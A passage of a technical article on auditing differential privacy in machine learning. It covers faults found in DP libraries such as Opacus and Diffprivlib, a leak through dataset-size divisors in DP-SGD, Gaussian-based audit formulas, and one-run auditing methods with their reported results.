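| SmartNoise SDK | The covariance code clips a copy of the data but then uses the original, so one extreme value can change the result without limit |
| Diffprivlib | Linear regression sets part of its noise from each feature's lower bound and ignores the upper one; a feature that runs from 0 to 10 gets no noise there |
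| Synthcity | The noise formula in one algorithm can give zero |
| MOSTLY AI | Two computations each use the full epsilon, but the library counts it once |
| Private-PGM | One algorithm understates how much a record can change its scores, although the original research code had the right value |
| dpmm | Two algorithms infer the range of possible values from the private data |
| Opacus | The code uses the private number of training examples to scale its updates |

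The eighth library was SmartNoise SQL, where a wrong formula makes the reported epsilon too high. This errs on the safe side, although the paper's count of 13 privacy violations seems to include it. The tool found nothing wrong in the parts of JAX-Privacy, OpenDP, PipelineDP and Google's differential privacy library that it tested.

Most of the faults are simple programming errors, and few involve the mathematics of noise. Diffprivlib's logistic regression, for example, builds its list of possible labels from the training data. If only one person in the data has a rare disease, the list reveals that someone has it, however much noise the library adds later. Many of the libraries also mishandled infinite or undefined values. A comparison with an undefined value usually comes out false, so a check that should clip the value can leave it unchanged.

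Readers can't use these results to rank the libraries by safety, because Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each implementation once they found a fault in it. They reported the faults to the maintainers and allowed 60 days for repairs before publication.

### When the divisor gives away the dataset's size

The fault in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training, raises a question about the standard analysis of DP-SGD. That analysis usually treats each step as releasing the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but real code then divides this sum by a batch size. The division doesn't weaken privacy if the divisor is the same with and without the canary, because anyone could divide an already private sum by the same number. But Wang, Cui and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that the divisor often depends on the data.

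Many programs divide by the expected batch size, the number of examples $N$ times the sampling probability $q$. Adding one example changes the divisor from $Nq$ to $(N+1)q$, which multiplies the noise in the update by $N/(N+1)$. Because every parameter receives noise of the same size, an attacker who sees a large model's update can estimate the noise level very precisely and work out whether the dataset has $N$ or $N+1$ examples, almost regardless of the canary's own gradient. A similar leak can occur when the code divides by the actual size of the random batch.

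Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods on datasets of four and five examples drawn from standard image collections. They ran a single training step 10,000 times, and all four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. For the three methods that depend on Opacus, they used a version of the library that matched the published description of the method, so they tested the algorithms as described, which differ from the code that the methods' inventors ran. They say that earlier audits, including the 2023 one, could not have found the problem because those audits tested the noisy sum without the division.

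Adding a fifth example to a dataset of four changes the noise level by 20%, which is easy to detect, but four examples are too few to train a useful model. In a dataset of 60,000, one more example changes the noise level by only one part in 60,000. An attacker can estimate the noise level from a single update to a model with 1.5 million parameters only to within about one part in 1,700, and would need to combine more than a thousand steps to see the difference clearly. Auditing datasets of this size was impractical for Wang and colleagues, so they calculated the guarantee they could derive for 60,000 images. For methods that divide by the expected batch size, it is still weaker than the claimed one. As they acknowledge, this indicates a possible violation. When batches are random, their calculation gives the attacker extra information, so the true leakage could be smaller.

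Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down to a whole number. This removes the problem for most dataset sizes but makes it worse for a few. With a sampling probability of 0.005, datasets of 59,998 and 59,999 examples both give a divisor of 299, and the usual guarantee holds. Adding one more example raises the divisor to 300. That changes the noise level by one part in 300, which an attacker who knows all the other examples could detect in a single update to the larger model. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including this one.

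Cebere told Opacus's developers about the problem more than two years before the 2026 paper, after an audit on a small dataset found an epsilon of about 2.5 where the library reported 1.2. That audit found no gap on large datasets. Wang and colleagues reply that the audit used models with few parameters, which give the attacker few chances to measure the noise.

The division leaks only the size of the dataset, which is harmless if that size is already public. The guarantee should then cover replacing one example with another instead of adding or removing one, which can double the change that the noise must hide. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries take a public dataset size from the user, or else release a noisy one and include that release in the privacy accounting. A trainer who wants to keep the size secret could divide by a constant chosen without looking at the data, and adjust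 the learning rate to compensate.

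## The 2023 audit: a close measurement from two training runs

Tramèr and colleagues could train 200,000 models because MNIST models are small. Nobody can do that with a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Nasr and colleagues therefore designed the 2023 audit to need only two training runs. They also tested whether the proof for DP-SGD is tight on datasets that the attacker did not choose.

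### Using the shape of the noise

Earlier audits assumed nothing about how the training method protects privacy, so they could test any method, but they needed enough trials to observe the rare outcomes in which an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee comes closest to failing. The 2023 audit uses the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. If measurements are known to follow a bell curve, a modest sample is enough to estimate the curve's centre and width, which determine how often extreme values occur even if none appear in the sample.

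The method builds on a framework by Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su. Let $P$ be the distribution of training results without the canary and $Q$ the distribution with it. Their trade-off function gives the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can reach at each false positive rate $\alpha$:

$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf_{\phi}\{\mathrm{FN}_\phi:\ \mathrm{FP}_\phi\le\alpha\},$$

where $\phi$ ranges over all decision rules. An $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee only requires this curve to stay above two straight lines. The true curve for Gaussian noise bends, and it touches those lines only near its ends, where one of the two error rates is tiny.

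Suppose the attacker has to tell apart two bell curves of unit variance whose means differ by $\mu$. The trade-off function is then

$$G_\mu(\alpha)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy if no pair of neighbouring datasets has a trade-off function below this curve. Solving for mu gives the formula that the audit uses:

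$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FP})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FN}).$$

As before, the auditor replaces each observed error rate with its upper confidence limit, which turns the result into a lower bound on mu. An exact formula converts mu into epsilon and delta:

$$\delta=\Phi(b-a)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-b-a),\qquad\text{where } a=\varepsilon/\mu\ \text{ and }\ b=\mu/2.$$

Nasr and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, for which mu is about 0.25. An attack has a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of about 0.69, measured over enough trials that sampling error doesn't matter. The old formula gives an epsilon of $\ln(0.31/0.23)$, or 0.3, which makes the proof look loose even though no attack with that false positive rate could do better against this mechanism. The new formula gives a mu of about 0.24, which matches the true value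 to within rounding.

To show an epsilon of 1 here with the old formula, the attacker would need a threshold so strict that a false positive occurs only once in about 18,000 trials, and then enough trials to estimate that rate precisely. When Nasr and colleagues returned to the worst-case setting of 2021, they needed 100 million observations to come close to the provable epsilon with the old formula and about 1,000 with the new one.

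### A score from every training step

Even 1,000 observations would be expensive if each required a separate training run. The audit avoids this by collecting observations at every step. It assumes white-box access, meaning that the auditor sees every update during training. At each step:

1. The trainer draws two random batches and adds up the clipped gradients in each.
2. The trainer adds fresh noise to both sums, and adds a canary gradient to the second. The canary has the maximum length $C$ and is zero for every parameter except one.
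3. The auditor computes the dot product of the canary gradient with each noisy sum and records the two results as scores.

After rescaling, the scores follow $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ without the canary and $\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)$ with it, where $\sigma$ is the noise level relative to the clipping norm. Ordinary training examples hardly change these distributions, because each barely affects the canary's one parameter. Nasr and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 network for 2,500 steps, which yields 2,500 scores of each kind. The 2021 gradient attacker combined all the steps into one guess per run.

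The published pseudocode collects both sets of scores along a single training path, while the extended version by Nasr and colleagues describes two trained models. Either way, the audit takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

The scores give a lower bound on the leakage of one step, and the auditor still has to work out the total. Gaussian guarantees combine simply:

$$\mu_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}.$$

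For example, 2,500 steps with a mu of 0.02 each have a total mu of $0.02\times\sqrt{2500}=1$, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 4.4 at a delta of $10^{-5}$.

DP-SGD is more complicated because each example enters a batch only with some probability, so the trade-off function of a step is not Gaussian. In most of their experiments, Nasr and colleagues insert the canary at every step, infer the noise level from the scores, and use a numerical accountant to calculate the total privacy loss for the stated sampling probability and number of steps.

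The final epsilon is therefore partly measured and partly calculated. The experiment measures the noise and tests whether ordinary gradients hide the canary. It assumes that batches are sampled correctly, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the audit would probably miss a sampling fault. The conversion to epsilon also assumes that the noise distribution has the expected shape, because the auditor never observes the rare outcomes directly.

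### Results on ordinary datasets

Nasr and colleagues computed epsilon from their scores with the old and the new formula, and with two kinds of interval for the error rates. One was the Clopper-Pearson interval. The other was a Bayesian credible interval, which usually gives higher values. They note that the two intervals make different kinds of statement about uncertainty, and that it is unclear whether the approximations in the Bayesian method preserve a sound lower bound. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with WRN-16, an image-recognition network that reached about 79% accuracy at an epsilon of 8:

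| Provable epsilon | Old formula, Clopper-Pearson | Old formula, Bayesian | New formula, Clopper-Pearson | New formula, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 2.65 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.07 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

(At 16, the two old-formula results are identical for every dataset and network in the paper, which looks like a copying error.)

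The choice of data made little difference. At a provable epsilon of 4, the new formula with Clopper-Pearson intervals gave values between 3.14 and 3.54 for WRN-16, a second CIFAR-10 network, the Purchase shopping records, and images of random pixels with random labels.

In the 2021 audit, the gradient attacker fell well short of the provable epsilon on ordinary data. An attacker with the same powers came much closer in the 2023 audit, so most of the earlier gap probably came from the old formula and the small number of trials, and little of it from variation in the data. This supports the 2021 paper's conclusion that theorists would gain little by assuming natural data, at least against attackers who can insert gradients and see every update.

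A more precise audit can also reverse a comparison between models. WRN-16 appeared to leak more than WRN-40, a larger network of the same type, under the older methods, but WRN-40 leaked slightly more under the new formula.

### Attackers with less access

Most people who contribute training data can't insert a gradient, so Nasr and colleagues also tested attackers who insert an example but still see every update. These attackers start from an ordinary example and adjust it until its gradient is nearly at right angles to the average gradient of similar data, which makes its effect easier to detect. On WRN-16, the epsilon measured with this attack was close to the provable epsilon for values below 10, but on the other CIFAR-10 network the gap was large.

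The result for WRN-16 may be too high. Nasr and colleagues estimated the leakage per step from only the first 250 of 2,500 steps. They report that these steps leak more than the entire run, which can't be literally true because the run includes them. Presumably they applied the early rate to all 2,500 steps, although they also found that later steps on CIFAR-10 leak less.

With black-box access, the auditor sees only the finished model. Each training run yields one score, so two runs are not enough. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it, at a provable epsilon of 8. Their highest estimate of epsilon was about 1.6, for WRN-16 on CIFAR-10, and they found no leakage on random images. Later black-box audits came closer to the provable epsilon, including one by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, who chose the model's starting parameters to achieve this.

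Earlier work by Carlini and others had suggested that clipping might protect privacy to some extent even without noise. Nasr and colleagues tested this with the same black-box set-up. The empirical epsilon was 23.4 with a clipping norm of 0.1, 26.8 with a norm of 1 and 41.0 with a norm of 10. The highest value they could have measured with this number of models was 44.0. They conclude that clipping alone provides no privacy.

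With 1,000 models of each kind, the old formula could not have given a value above about 5.6. The higher figures come from extrapolating along the Gaussian curve, which the scores are not guaranteed to follow without added noise, so the exact values deserve little weight. Still, the canary's loss clearly differed between the two groups of models, so clipping had not hidden the canary's effect.

### Three planted faults

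Nasr and colleagues tested whether the audit could find mistakes in code by planting three faults in DP-SGD and auditing a single training step with a claimed epsilon of 1.27. They compared the new formula with three older methods.

In the first faulty version, the code averages the gradients and then clips the average, so one example can contribute far more than it should. Every method detected this fault, but the older ones gave an epsilon below 10, which might suggest that some protection remained. The new formula gave an epsilon above 35.

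The second fault was that the code chose the seed for its noise generator from only 100 values, so it could produce only 100 different sets of noise. The new formula and one of the older methods detected this. The official private training example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, had a similar fault. It reused a seed when adding noise to different groups of parameters.

In the third version, the noise was slightly too small, a milder form of the fault that Tramèr and colleagues had found. The new formula detected the problem once the true epsilon reached 1.57, while the older methods still had not detected it at 2.17.

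The assumption about the shape of the noise matters less for finding bugs. A correct Gaussian step can't produce error rates below its trade-off curve, so if an attack's error rates fall below that curve by more than sampling error allows, the code is wrong whatever its noise looks like. Only the size of the resulting epsilon, such as the 35 for misplaced clipping, depends on the assumed shape.

### The problem with choosing the best threshold

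To turn scores into error rates, the auditor needs a threshold above which a score counts as "present". In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs using models that they then discarded. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried many thresholds on the same scores they used to compute the bound, and reported the one that gave the highest bound. They admit this makes the bound "technically not valid", but say the approach had become common practice.

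Their defence is that the choice hardly matters with the new formula. If the scores are Gaussian, a threshold $z$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(1-\mathrm{FP})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FN})=\frac{z}{\sigma}-\frac{z-1}{\sigma}=\frac{1}{\sigma},$$

and $z$ drops out. Every threshold leads to the same mu.

Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this holds for the true error rates but not for rates estimated from a sample, which contain sampling error. They simulated audits with perfectly Gaussian scores, so the argument should have applied exactly. With a mu of 2 and 10,000 scores of each kind, the reported bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits, whereas a 95% confidence bound should do so in at most 5%. With 1,000 scores of each kind, it did so in 8.9%, so more data made the problem worse.

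They also reran the 2023 method on CIFAR-10, with a different network from those in the original paper, and averaged the results over 16 audits:

| Provable epsilon | Best threshold on the same scores | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| 16 | 14.08 | 11.95 |

Across all the recomputed audits that had this problem, valid bounds were 5% to 93% smaller, and the 93% comes from the first row here. At an epsilon of 1, almost nothing remains of the 2023 method's result. At an epsilon of 8, the valid bound is still two thirds of the provable epsilon, which shows substantial leakage but is hardly "tight". The uncorrected results also varied a lot between audits, with a standard deviation of about 1 at an epsilon of 8.

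Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are more cautious than they need to be. If all thresholds are equivalent, as argued, a simpler solution is to fix the threshold halfway between the two expected means before looking at any scores. Dorseuil and colleagues confirm that a threshold fixed in advance is valid, but report no recomputed figures for one. They also leave out Bayesian intervals, so they do not test the method that produced the original paper's 7.09.

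The objection matters more for finding faults than for estimating leakage, because an inflated bound can make correct code look faulty. Of the three planted faults, the slightly weak noise most needs its detection rechecked, because 1.57 is so close to the claimed 1.27.

### From two runs to one

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, three of the eight people behind the 2023 audit, then cut the number of training runs to one in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, published the same year without Carlini as a coauthor. They flip a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, train the model once, and then guess the result of each flip. They can skip the canaries they are least sure about. If training satisfies an epsilon of 1, they should get at most about 73% of the guesses right on average, ignoring delta, so a clearly higher share rules out that epsilon.

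This method needs few assumptions about the training algorithm and works with black-box or white-box access. But it reduces each score to a right or wrong guess, which again limits the epsilon it can demonstrate. Even 5,000 correct guesses out of 5,000 would demonstrate an epsilon of only about 7.4 at 95% confidence.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores themselves. For each canary, they add up its white-box scores $X_t$ from all $T$ steps and divide by $\sqrt T$. If the trainer includes the canary in each batch with probability $q$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the total approximately follows

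$$\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\ \text{ without the canary},\qquad \mathcal N\big(\sqrt T\,qC,\ \sigma^2+q(1-q)C^2\big)\ \text{ with it}.$$

They estimate the mean and variance of both curves from thousands of canaries and report the lowest epsilon compatible with the uncertainty in these four numbers. The method uses no threshold, so the objection from Dorseuil and colleagues does not apply.

This audit demonstrated an epsilon of about 6.7 on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries at a provable epsilon of 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.3 on the same task, and a later refinement that uses trade-off functions gave 4.7. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Only the black-box version of the 2023 audit needs thousands of training runs, although Agrawal and colleagues describe the audit itself as needing them.

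Their audit can also detect faulty batch sampling, because the canaries enter batches at random like any other example. They planted three faults in training with a claimed epsilon of 8:

| Planted fault | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 9.78 |
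| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 16.16 |

Only results above 8 reveal a fault, so the newer audit caught all three and the original one-run method caught none. But the newer audit requires white-box access and scores that are close to Gaussian. For typical settings, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the error from the Gaussian approximation is hundreds of times smaller than delta. Their confidence region is also approximate because they build it by resampling the scores, which guarantees the stated confidence only as the number of canaries grows large.
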